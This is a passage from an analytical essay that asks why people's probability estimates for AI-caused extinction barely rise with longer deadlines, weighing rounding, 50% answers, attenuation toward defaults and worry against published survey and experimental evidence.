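The specialists' average estimates closely match a constant risk over time. The other forecasters' averages started more than twice as high but ended at almost the same figure, so they rose much too slowly to match a constant risk. The two groups would seem to agree if we had only their hundred-year figures.

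Some of this flatness comes from averaging. Suppose half of the other forecasters had given 0% for ten years, half had given 26%, and all of them had applied the formula correctly. Over a century, the first half would have stayed at 0% and the second half would have reached 95%. Their average would have been 48%, not far above the 42% that the real group gave. Disagreement among people who each reason correctly can therefore make a group's mean look too flat. Averaging can't explain all of the flatness here, because the imaginary group would average 26% for 25 years, and the real one gave 18%.

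Alternatively, the forecasters may have been right not to assume a constant risk. Tetlock and colleagues recognise this objection for borders, where the danger may come in waves, but they don't think it applies to the period 1997–2022.

For AI the objection is much stronger. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, Karger says, the concerned group initially put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a broader set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Those outcomes included AI causing the human population to fall by at least half, together with a large drop in wellbeing.

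If the risk were constant over time, the concerned group's 25% would grow to about 98% over 1,000 years, and the sceptics' 0.1% to just over 1%. Neither group's answers were close to these figures. The participants had spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The answers would make sense if the concerned group expected most of the danger this century and the sceptics expected it later. In Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes much of the disagreement as being about timing.

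### Subjects that arouse less worry

If worry were the main cause of flatness over time, forecasts about frightening subjects should be flatter than forecasts about dull ones. The world-politics study allows a rough comparison, since most people find the spread of nuclear weapons more frightening than a border change between two distant countries. The forecasts about nuclear weapons differed from the constant-risk figures by an average of 0.07, and those about borders by 0.08. The difference is small, and it counts against worry as the main cause.

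The comparison has limits. Secession and border disputes often involve wars, so some forecasters may have found them upsetting too. The forecasters also understood some subjects better than others. Proliferation specialists were better than other people at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, while specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. And the error measure counts probabilities that rise too fast over longer periods as well as those that rise too slowly. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that people fail to adjust their probabilities for the length of the period only when they fear the event.

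Forecasters who thought that nuclear deterrence was fragile may well have been more worried than their colleagues, but their estimates of the probability of nuclear war still rose with the length of the period. They also gave higher probabilities than their colleagues did, and the correlation between this view and the probability given strengthened from 0.55 for ten years to 0.77 for a hundred.

Natural disasters test whether respondents can both express tiny probabilities and let them accumulate over time. Few people worry about asteroids or supervolcanoes, and the chance that they cause extinction is very small. A post that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar gives medians for extinction from natural causes of 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100. When the tournament took place in 2022, the end of 2050 was a little over three times as far away as the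 end of 2030, and the end of 2100 was about nine times as far. The medians for 2050 and 2100 are 3.5 and about 11 times the median for 2030, which is very close to what a constant risk would produce.

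## Round numbers, fifty percent and the pull toward a default

Someone who estimates a risk at 3% for one period and 7% for a longer one may write 5% both times. Answers to probability questions cluster at multiples of five and ten, so most written percentages stand for a range of estimates. When the answer is 5% or 10%, ordinary rounding can hide a threefold difference between two estimates but not a tenfold one.

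### An answer as an interval

Economists found heaping in surveys that ask for the percent chance of everyday events, such as losing a job or living to 75. Most of them treated the answers as exact. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari instead treat each answer as an interval and use the person's other answers to set its width. Someone who has answered 30% elsewhere in the survey evidently uses multiples of ten, so Manski and Molinari assume that the person's real estimates lie within 5 points of the written ones. If even one answer is 35%, the margin narrows to 2.5 points.

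People may round for two reasons. Some have a precise estimate and simplify it for the interviewer, while others have only a vague idea and use a round number to convey that. In the second case, there may be no exact figure to recover.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, applied a stricter version of the method to the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. They pooled seven waves of interviews from 2002 to 2014, averaging 107 answers per person. Three of the questions show how the answers pile up.

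| Answer | US economic depression within ten years | Mutual funds up in a year | Own medical costs of $8,000 or more next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4% | 24.7% | 7.9% |
| 0% or 100% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| 25% or 75% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Another multiple of ten | 39.8% | 37.8% | 41.9% |
| Another multiple of five | 5.5% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Any other number | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| No answer | 6.9% | 15.7% | 0.9% |

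People rounded their answers about an economic depression and about rising mutual funds in much the same way, although one is a threat and the other is good news. Fear therefore doesn't seem necessary for answers to cluster at round numbers. People rounded less when asked about large medical bills, perhaps because many thought such bills were unlikely and wanted a number between 0% and 10%.

Giustinelli and colleagues found that between 40% and 61% of respondents, depending on the topic, rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, while only 3% to 7% did the opposite. They therefore work out a separate margin for each part of the scale. If a person answers four questions about their finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85%, they treat the 5 as 2.5–7.5% and the 85 as 82.5–87.5%, but the 30 as 25–35% and the 60 as 55–65%.

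Rounding is also a fairly stable habit. From one wave to the next, about 80% of people rounded to the same degree or moved to a neighbouring category. Those with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less. If this pattern holds for AI researchers, they should round relatively finely, especially as most of their answers about extinction are near the bottom of the scale. AI Impacts could check this, because each researcher gave many percentages in the survey.

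### How much a reported 5% can hide

Suppose a person rounds to the nearest multiple of some unit, such as 5 percentage points, and their answer is *k* units. Their estimate must have been between *k* − ½ and *k* + ½ units. The largest possible ratio between two estimates that produce the same answer is therefore

(k + ½) / (k − ½) = (2k + 1) / (2k − 1)

| Answer | Rounded to the nearest | Range of estimates | Largest ratio hidden |
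|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 4.5–5.5% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 5 points | 2.5–7.5% | 3 |
| 10% | 5 points | 7.5–12.5% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 points | 5–15% | 3 |
| 50% | 50 points | 25–75% | 3 |
| 0% | 5 points | 0–2.5% | no limit |

The ratio is highest when *k* is 1, so two estimates that round to the same answer above zero can differ by at most a factor of three. Estimates that round to zero can differ by any factor, since 2% and 0.0002% both do.

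If the risk per year is constant, the total risk triples when the period is about three times as long. A risk of 2.5% over ten years reaches 7.5% after about 31 years, so a person who rounds to the nearest 5% might give 5% for both ten years and thirty. Over a hundred years the risk would be 22%, which they would round to 20%. Rounding doesn't explain why a respondent would give 10% for both a decade and a century. Even if they round to the nearest 10% and their ten-year estimate is as low as 5%, a constant risk would reach 40% over the century.

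Rounding explains more if the person expects most of the danger to come early. Someone who puts the risk at 3% in the next ten years and 7% over the century has good reason to give two similar answers, and rounding to the nearest five turns both into 5%.

People may also round to steps that widen as the numbers grow, such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Someone who picks the nearest step would write 5% for anything from 3% to 7.5%, a 2.5-fold range. If they judge nearness by ratio instead, 5% covers 2.2% to 7.1%, a 3.2-fold range. Rounding would hide a tenfold difference only if they used nothing but powers of ten, so that 10% stood for anything from about 3% to 32%, and in that case they would never write 5%.

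### Rounded medians

The same limits apply to a group's median if nobody rounds more coarsely than to the nearest ten. If the median answer is 5%, at least half of the group wrote 5% or less, so their estimates are at most 7.5%. At least half wrote 5% or more, so their estimates are at least 2.5%. The median estimate therefore lies between 2.5% and 7.5%. By the same reasoning, a median answer of 10% means a median estimate between 5% and 15%.

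Rounding could hide some effect of the deadline in the AI Impacts survey. The general and hundred-year versions of the extinction question both had medians of 5% in 2023. At the extreme, the underlying medians could have been 7.5% and 2.5%, which would put two thirds of the risk after the first hundred years. But researchers near the median would have had to round down in one group and up in the other, and there is no obvious reason why they would. The means of 16.2% and 14.4% also make such a large difference unlikely, because rounding up and down mostly cancels out in an average.

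Rounding can also enlarge small differences. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who round to multiples of 25%. If one sees a 37% chance of living past 75 and the other sees a 38% chance, the first answers 25% and the second answers 50%.

Rounding is as much a reason to doubt a doubled median as an unchanged one. AI Impacts' general median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. With rounding, an answer of 5% could stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and 10% for anything from 5% to 15%. The underlying median may therefore not have moved, or it may have risen as much as sixfold. The doubled median for the loss-of-control question in 2023 is ambiguous in the same way.

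### What the finer digits are worth

Rounding only matters if it discards something the respondent knew. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts of world events that 1,832 volunteers made for the Good Judgment Project. The volunteers chose their own numbers, and gave multiples of ten 49% of the time and other multiples of five 25% of the time.

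Friedman and colleagues then made the forecasts coarser. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much this raised the Brier score, a measure of error.

| Average increase in error | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
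| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. But replacing exact numbers with seven categories clearly removed real information from their forecasts, while it removed almost none from the untrained forecasters'.

The lowest of the seven bins, the relevant one for AI risk, runs from 0% to 14%, so forecasts of 1%, 5% and 10% were all rounded to 7%. This raised superforecasters' error on such forecasts by an average of 86%. For the volunteers as a whole, it raised error by an average of 3% but slightly reduced it on the median question. When Friedman and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead, rounding reduced the volunteers' error by 1% on average and by 7.5% on the median question. That score severely penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong, and moving them to 7% reduced the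 penalty.

So when ordinary respondents answer 5% to two versions of a question, rounding may not have lost much information, because their unrounded numbers might not have been informative either. This is an extrapolation, since the forecasts in the study looked ahead 76 days on average, and nobody can score a forecast about the next hundred years in time to be useful.

According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, Barbara Mellers found in the same project that volunteers who used finer numbers were more accurate on average. But when Friedman and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy and effort, the finer distinctions of volunteers who more often avoided multiples of ten held no more information than other people's. Numeracy and education made no clear difference either. Finer distinctions did hold more information among volunteers who had an hour of training in probability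 or who answered more questions. The link with answering more questions is partly statistical, since a loss of accuracy from rounding is easier to detect in someone who has made many forecasts.

### When a round number has no estimate behind it

The threefold limit depends on the assumption that a person who writes 10% has an estimate near 10%. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, found that this is often untrue. He used the Survey of Economic Expectations, which asks Americans about their income, future Social Security benefits and the stock market in a way that reveals contradictory answers.

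In the stock market question, respondents imagine a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund and give the lowest and highest amounts it could be worth in a year. Suppose someone says $950 and $1,150, and is then asked for the percent chance that it will be worth more than $900. Since their lowest amount was $950, they should be nearly certain. If they say 50%, their answers conflict by almost 50 points, and Gouret concludes that they have only a very vague idea of what the investment will be worth.

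He makes some allowance for loose language, because people don't take "lowest possible" literally. In an earlier study of household income, some people had to estimate the chance that their income would fall below the amount they had just called the lowest possible, and their median answer was 20%.

Even with that allowance, most of the 50% answers and many multiples of ten were what Gouret calls gross rounding, on all three subjects. A 10% from someone who rounds this way can stand for a range much wider than 5–15%, and the threefold limit doesn't apply. They might write 10% for both a decade and a century because they have no clear estimate for either.

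We don't know how many AI researchers answer this way. Gouret's respondents were members of the public, many of whom may know little about mutual funds, while AI researchers at least know the technology. But people have seen the stock market rise and fall many times, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

### Fifty as "I don't know"

Gross rounding is most common at 50%. Several surveys in the 1990s got far too many answers of exactly 50% when people estimated the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to surveys where people have to come up with their own number. They argue that some people think "fifty-fifty", meaning they have no idea, and write 50%. In their two studies, the blip vanished when people could answer on a scale with explicit options.

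Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, then studied what makes the blip at 50% larger or smaller. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, offered two ways to correct surveys that had already used an open answer box. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50% on a numerical scale and redistribute the excess among other answers. They applied the corrections to judgments by experts on groundwater pollution, so they evidently thought specialists could produce the blip too.

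*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) provides further evidence that the blip at 50% comes from thinking in words. In the experiment, 1,202 people read an intelligence analyst's forecast about a group of civilians in danger and judged what probability the analyst had in mind. Some read only that an outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", while others read a range, such as 60–90%, with or without the word. The blip was stronger among people who read only the word. These people were interpreting someone else's estimate, but the result fits Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin's explanation.

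*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) reports a survey in which 1,020 people gave the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, then said whether their number was a good estimate or they didn't really know. They were more likely to choose "don't know" after answering 50% than after other answers. People with less education and weaker numeracy were more likely to answer 50%, and their greater tendency to say "don't know" accounted for this difference.

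A person's chance of dying in the next ten years depends on facts such as their age and illnesses. In the study, the probabilities people gave were less correlated with their age, diseases and visits to specialists if they said after answering that they didn't know. Worry about their own death might explain this, but not knowing is a simpler explanation.

Throwing out every 50% and trusting the rest would be a mistake. Gouret (2017), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used the contradictions in the stock market question to identify answers that carried no information. At least 65% of the fifties were uninformative, but fifties made up at most 70% of all the uninformative answers he identified. So for every 100 people who answered 50%, at least 28 others gave a different number that was also uninformative. Deleting the fifties would keep those other answers and might remove as many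 as 35 real estimates.

### What fifties do to a mean and a median

Answers of 50% that only mean "I don't know" affect a survey's averages in the same way as careless answers. They bring the ratio between the mean estimates for a short and a long period closer to 1, but a few of them barely change a low median. They could hold the median at 50% only if they made up close to half of all answers.

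AI Impacts used an open answer box, so its survey was exposed to the blip at 50%. At most a quarter of the researchers in 2023 gave more than 24% on the general extinction question, so no more than a quarter can have written 50%. Suppose that 10% of the researchers in each group wrote 50% to mean "I don't know". Without them, the general mean would fall from 16.2% to 12.4% and the hundred-year mean from 14.4% to 10.4%, but the gap between them would widen only from 1.8 to 2 points. Answers of 50% therefore can't explain why the means with and without the deadline are so close in this survey, or why the median is 5%.

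A survey of the public could be more vulnerable to the pull toward 50%, because less numerate people are more likely to give that answer. Changing the answer format can help. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly gave each person in a representative Dutch sample one of three ways to answer questions about their health: the usual empty box, a line from 0% to 100%, or the same line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. Both lines reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among less numerate people. If anything, answers on the lines were slightly more closely related to people's actual health and behaviour.

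Giustinelli and colleagues would also let respondents give a range if they don't have a single number in mind. Someone who has no idea about AI and extinction could then answer "anywhere from 0% to 100%", and nobody would mistake that answer for an estimate of 50%.

### A pull toward the middle

A person doesn't have to choose between giving an estimate and giving up. They may start from a default, such as 50%, and move only part of the way toward what they have worked out. This is attenuation, and the simplest version is

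reported = λp + (1 − λ)d

Here *p* is the probability they would give if they were sure of their reasoning, *d* is the default, and *λ* is the weight on their own reasoning, from 0 to 1. Suppose *λ* is one half and the default is 50%. Someone who works out 2% for a short period and 20% for a long one then reports 26% and 35%, so the second estimate is about a third higher than the first instead of ten times as high.

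Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied this pull in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). People in their experiments chose between gambles, revised their beliefs after seeing new evidence, and made economic forecasts. They also said how unsure they were of their answers. The less sure they were, the less their answers changed with the probabilities in the problem, and the closer they stayed to an intermediate value. Making a problem more complicated had the same effect.

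*Behavioral Attenuation* (2024), a later paper by Enke, Graeber, Ryan Oprea and Jeffrey Yang, reports more than 30 experiments on topics including savings, taxes, advertising and memory. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less sure responded less to the facts that should have guided their decision. When a problem had a correct solution, people as a group always responded too weakly.

A problem about advertising gives people little to dread, so these experiments are good evidence that uncertainty can flatten answers without fear. In most of them, though, the researchers supplied the important numbers. A respondent to an AI survey has to come up with *p* as well, and nobody else can observe it. The formula limits what attenuation can explain, but without an observable *p* it is still easy to blame attenuation for any flat answer.

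### Why a 5% answer leaves little room for 50%

Because *p* can't be negative, the reported number must be at least (1 − *λ*) × *d*. The weight on the default, 1 − *λ*, is therefore at most the reported number divided by *d*.

| Reported answer | Most weight on a default of 50% | On a default of 20% | On a default of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

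Someone who answers 5% can have given a default of 50% at most 10% of the weight, and that much only if their own estimate was zero. A strong pull toward 50% therefore can't explain a 5% answer. It fits even less well with the LEAP experts' median of 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030, which allows the default at most 0.6% of the weight.

Weak attenuation can still matter if the person's own estimates are tiny. With a weight of 9% on a default of 50%, estimates of 0.1% and 1% become 4.6% and 5.4%, and both round to 5%. The original estimates differ tenfold, but only by about one percentage point. Estimates of 1% and 10% would become 5.4% and 13.6%, and the difference would be easy to see.

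A pull toward 50% is unlikely to be what keeps the researchers' median at 5%. A large group of them would have to hold tiny estimates and all give 50% nearly the same small weight. With a weight of 4% they would report about 2%, and with a weight of 20% they would report about 10%. About a quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or lower, so they must have given 50% very little weight.

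A median near 50% leaves much more room for the pull toward a default. When Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk, the median before the talk was in the 40–60% range. Someone who reports 50% may believe it or may have relied entirely on the default, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Other defaults

People can start from a default other than 50%. When AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, an equal split would have given each outcome 20%. A researcher who started there and reported 5% for "extremely bad", the median answer, could have given the equal split up to 25% of the weight. That is a real pull, but at least 75% of the weight would still be on the researcher's own judgment.

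A default of zero would not change the ratio between estimates. If someone assumes extinction is impossible until they have a reason to believe otherwise, and then moves only halfway from zero, estimates of 1% and 10% become 0.5% and 5%, which are both too low but still differ by a factor of ten.

The most troublesome default is one close to the reported number, because the formula then barely limits its weight. A researcher who starts from 5% because it seems suitably small can give it any weight and still report about 5%. If many researchers started there, that would explain why the medians for the general and hundred-year questions were equal. But they can't all have given it a heavy weight, since the middle half of their answers spanned 19 percentage points. The median's rise to 10% in 2024 also shows that a default wasn't holding it at 5%, unless the default itself had changed.

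Defaults can also differ from person to person. Someone who follows the AI debate may start from their own undated p(doom). Suppose theirs is 10%. They then work through the question properly and estimate a 10% risk over a century, which at a constant rate implies about 1% over a decade. They only partly trust this reasoning, so they give it a weight of 40% and their p(doom) a weight of 60%. The weighted averages are 6.4% for the decade and 10% for the century. They round to the nearest ten and report 10% for both periods.

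Rounding alone would have produced answers of 0% and 10%, and attenuation alone 6.4% and 10%. Together they turn a tenfold difference into two answers of 10%, as long as the p(doom) gets a weight of at least 44%. The answers would be the same whether the person arrived at that p(doom) through years of reading or in a moment of alarm.

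## Telling these explanations apart from worry

Misreading, carelessness, poor arithmetic and rounding can all flatten answers without emotion, but emotion may flatten them too. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argue that probability matters less to people when an outcome stirs strong feelings, even if that outcome is worth no more money than a duller one.

### Kisses, shocks and side effects

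In one of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of those who imagined getting their choice for certain, 35% preferred the kiss, compared with 70% of those who imagined only a 1% chance of getting it. The kiss apparently kept more of its appeal than the money as the chance shrank.

In another experiment, people imagined a study with some chance of a short, painful electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid it. Others imagined a $20 penalty instead. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) report in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that the median payment to avoid the shock was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. That is an increase of less than half, while the payment to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold.

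The kiss result did not replicate in a larger test. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people, and 47% chose the kiss when the chance of getting it was 1%, compared with 51% when it was certain. The difference was small and in the opposite direction to the original result. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, the original paper's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the kiss experiment and none to replicate the shock experiment, which is closer to the fear of a catastrophe.

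Related experiments have produced conflicting results. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between gambles that risked a real electric shock. They distorted the probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies had with monetary losses, which suggests that dread made little difference. In *Money does not stink*, however, people were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with unpleasant smells than with the sums they would pay to avoid those smells. The second comparison is better because it matched the smells and the money for each person.

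Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, used the same kind of matching with medicines. They asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the matching sum of money.

A student choosing between two drugs might be willing to pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. If one drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia, the expected losses are 3 francs and 2.5 francs, so the drug that may cause insomnia is the better bet. A student who ignores the probabilities will choose the other drug, because they would pay less to avoid fever.

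The students chose the better bet 61% of the time when the outcomes were money and 49% of the time when they were side effects. Choosing at random would also give about 50%, so the second figure alone doesn't show that they ignored the probabilities. In a later experiment in the same paper, Pachur and colleagues tested this more directly by recording which information people looked at. People paid less attention to the probabilities when side effects were at stake.

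This pattern may have a less emotional cause. In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), McGraw, Shafir and Todorov point out that amounts of money are numbers, which people can easily combine with a probability. A 1% chance of losing $20 is worth about 20 cents, but there is no similar calculation for a 1% chance of a shock, a smell or a sleepless night. People may therefore respond weakly to the probability of almost anything except money, whether or not it stirs strong feelings.

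A better test would compare two outcomes of the same kind that differ only in the feelings they arouse. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) gives the example of two $100 vouchers, one for a romantic dinner and one for an electricity bill. People are less sensitive to the chance of winning the dinner voucher.

In a similar study, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in a million for others, and some of each group read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". With the plain description, the median payment was $100 for the larger risk and $25 for the smaller one. With the gruesome description, it was $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller one. Some groups had fewer than 20 students, so the higher payment for the smaller risk could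 easily be chance.

Even with the plain description, a tenfold difference in risk produced only a fourfold difference in what students would pay. Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that the word "cancer" may be frightening enough by itself. The answer options may also have narrowed the difference. Students chose from $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 and "$800 or more", so someone who would pay $100 to remove the larger risk could not offer $10 for the smaller one.

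### Prices are not beliefs

The people in these experiments were told a probability and neglected it. Respondents to an AI survey aren't given one, so worry can flatten their answers only by affecting what they believe or what they report instead of a belief.

A 1998 study that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe comes closer to measuring beliefs. In it, people judged the threat from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. They saw much more threat in the waste even when the stated risk and the consequences were identical. The extra outrage over the waste had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. People also responded the same way to nuclear waste whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

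According to *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021), information about a technology's benefits makes people feel better about it, and they then judge its risks to be lower. It is therefore plausible that feelings about AI push estimates up or down, but they can do this without making the estimates flat across time periods. If a worried respondent doubled every estimate, 2% for ten years and 18% for a hundred would become 4% and 36%, and the longer period would still be nine times as risky. A feeling produces flat answers only if it replaces all or most of the estimate.

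Vivid wording can make a part seem to matter more than the whole. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite an experiment in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism. This could be because people fear terrorism or simply because it is easier to picture, and the same two explanations could apply to the higher AI Impacts estimates for loss of control.

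### What each explanation predicts

Worry, low effort, innumeracy, rounding and misreading can each produce the same pair of flat answers. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the subject, the question or the respondents.

| Explanation | Flat on unemotional subjects too? | What should make answers less flat | Flattens means or medians? | More flatness among worried people, other things equal? |
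|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Less so | A calmer description of the harm | Both, if worry is common | Yes |
| Misreading | Yes | Clearer wording | Both, if it is common | No |
| Low effort | Yes | Better motivation, supervision | Mainly means, unless careless people share a number | No |
| Difficulty with probabilities | Yes | Higher numeracy, help with the arithmetic | Both | No |
| Rounding | Yes | A finer scale | Mainly medians | No |
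| 50% as "I don't know" | Yes | A visible scale, a "don't know" option | Mainly means | No |
| Pull toward a default | Yes | An easier question | Both | No |

"Other things equal" in the last column means comparing worried and calm people who read the question equally well, put in the same effort and are equally good with numbers. Otherwise, worry could be linked to flat estimates only because worried people differ in some other way.

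Flatness doesn't require worry, since it also occurs in forecasts on subjects that frighten few people, such as the fall of the Syrian regime or changes to distant borders. Worry could still make answers flatter on frightening subjects. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about a frightening event and a dull one that they consider about equally likely, because rounding and trouble with small numbers both depend on the size of the probability.

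The evidence on wording, effort and scales is indirect, because it comes mostly from questions that have nothing to do with deadlines. Once inattentive people were made to read properly, changing one word in a question affected the price they gave for a soda. Visible scales reduced the number of 50% answers about health. But a finer format doesn't necessarily make estimates less flat. When college graduates gave their estimates as "1 in X", the estimates fell sharply, but the ratio between the risk from AI and the total risk hardly changed.

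Comparing means with medians can rule out some explanations. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the hundred-year deadline made little difference to the mean or the median. A careless minority scattered across the scale would mainly have affected the mean, while rounding would mainly have affected the median, so neither alone can explain why both stayed nearly flat. Widespread misreading could explain it, but so could widespread worry or a common belief that most of the danger falls within the next century.

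### Forecasts of machines with experiences

Researchers and the public can both give probabilities that rise steeply with later dates when the question concerns AI but not a catastrophe. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. In one version, each person gave the probability that such a system already existed, would exist by 2034, and would exist by 2100.

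| Probability of AI with subjective experience | 2024 | 2034 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, median | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| Researchers, mean | 12% | 34% | 61% |
| Public, median | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Public, mean | 16% | 36% | 58% |

Both groups' medians clearly rise for later dates, the public's almost as steeply as the researchers'. So if either group's answers about extinction are flat, a general inability to take account of dates can't be the reason.

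The researchers' median estimate for 2034 was 25 times as high as their median for 2024, but their mean was less than three times as high. At least half of them gave 1% or less for 2024, yet the mean was 12%, so a minority must have given high probabilities. Some of this minority may sincerely believe that today's systems have experiences, while others may have answered carelessly or written 50% because they had no idea. In either case, their high answers pulled the ratio between the means toward 1, as the formula for careless answers predicts.

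The respondents also seem to have taken the far future seriously. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the probability that AI will never have subjective experience, and the mean answer was 29% among researchers and 37% among the public. Adding the mean probability that AI will have it by 2100 gives 90% for researchers and 95% for the public. These totals should be a little below 100%, because AI could first have subjective experience after 2100. However, the "never" figures include people who had answered the other version of the main question.

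In that other version, people named the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median years were 2030, 2050 and 2100 for researchers, and 2030, 2050 and 2075 for the public. These years are all suspiciously round, so heaping affects dates as well as percentages. The public's 90% by 2075 also fits badly with its 60% by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the second version produced earlier dates because it didn't let people answer "never".

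How strongly this survey counts against worry as an explanation depends on how calm people are about conscious machines. They aren't entirely calm, since 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Each person also saw all three dates together, as on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so the contrast with the flat AI Impacts medians could come from the number of dates shown at once.

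A survey could separate the effect of the subject from that of the format by asking one random group about extinction and another about subjective experience, using the same three dates for both. If worry causes flatness, estimates for extinction should rise less across the dates than those for subjective experience. They might also rise less because people expect a catastrophe either soon after advanced AI arrives or not at all, so the survey should also ask people for their reasons.

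### Measuring worry and risk in the same people

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It also asked how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years, using verbal answer categories such as "moderately likely".

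After weighting answers to represent the adult population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and 28% worried a fair amount or more. It also estimated that 9% considered extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

So at least 13 in every 100 people gave a higher answer for the longer period. That is a minimum, because someone who moved from "not at all likely" to "slightly likely" would not show up in these figures. The true share of flat answers could be as high as 87% or much lower. Still, a noticeable part of the public responded to the time horizon, even on a coarse scale and on a question as frightening as AI catastrophe.

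Most of the worried people thought extinction within 10 years was less than moderately likely. Out of every 100 people, 28 worried a fair amount and only 9 considered extinction in that period at least moderately likely, so at least 19 of the 28 worried without considering it that likely. People evidently don't just copy their level of worry onto the likelihood scale. For extinction within 50 years, the same calculation gives at least 6 of the 28, which is a much weaker result.

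People who gave extinction within 50 years a higher probability tended to worry more, but expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and other everyday harms are easier to imagine than extinction. If so, a general worry question mostly measures worry about other things, and researchers who want to test the affect reading should ask specifically about dread of extinction.

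Questions about worry can be ambiguous too. In a YouGov poll from the same month, 46% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" could mean that they thought it likely, that they thought it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious. Its own question about daily worry tried to isolate the anxiety. With the YouGov wording, concern might correlate with estimates only because some people treated both questions as being about likelihood.

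Asking only about worry would also miss people who feel good about AI. Someone who likes the technology may put the risk at 1% for every period because AI seems harmless to them, so their flat answer is based on feeling even though they aren't worried. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, so this group may not be small.

The published results don't show whether worried people gave flatter answers, but Rethink Priorities should be able to find out from its data by comparing the answers for 10 and 50 years among people with different levels of worry. A link wouldn't show whether worry flattened the answers, because people who conclude that AI is dangerous have a reason to worry, and their view of when the danger falls could also make their answers flat.

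An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could describe an AI catastrophe vividly to a random half of the respondents and drily to the rest, then randomly assign each person a deadline of ten or a hundred years. The arsenic study used this design but asked for a price instead of an estimate. Suppose the dry description produced average estimates of 2% for ten years and 10% for a hundred. If the vivid one produced 6% and 30%, fear would have raised the estimates without flattening them, whereas 12% and 13% would mean that fear had flattened them. Telling these results apart would require far larger groups than those at Harvard.

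### When worry works through another cause

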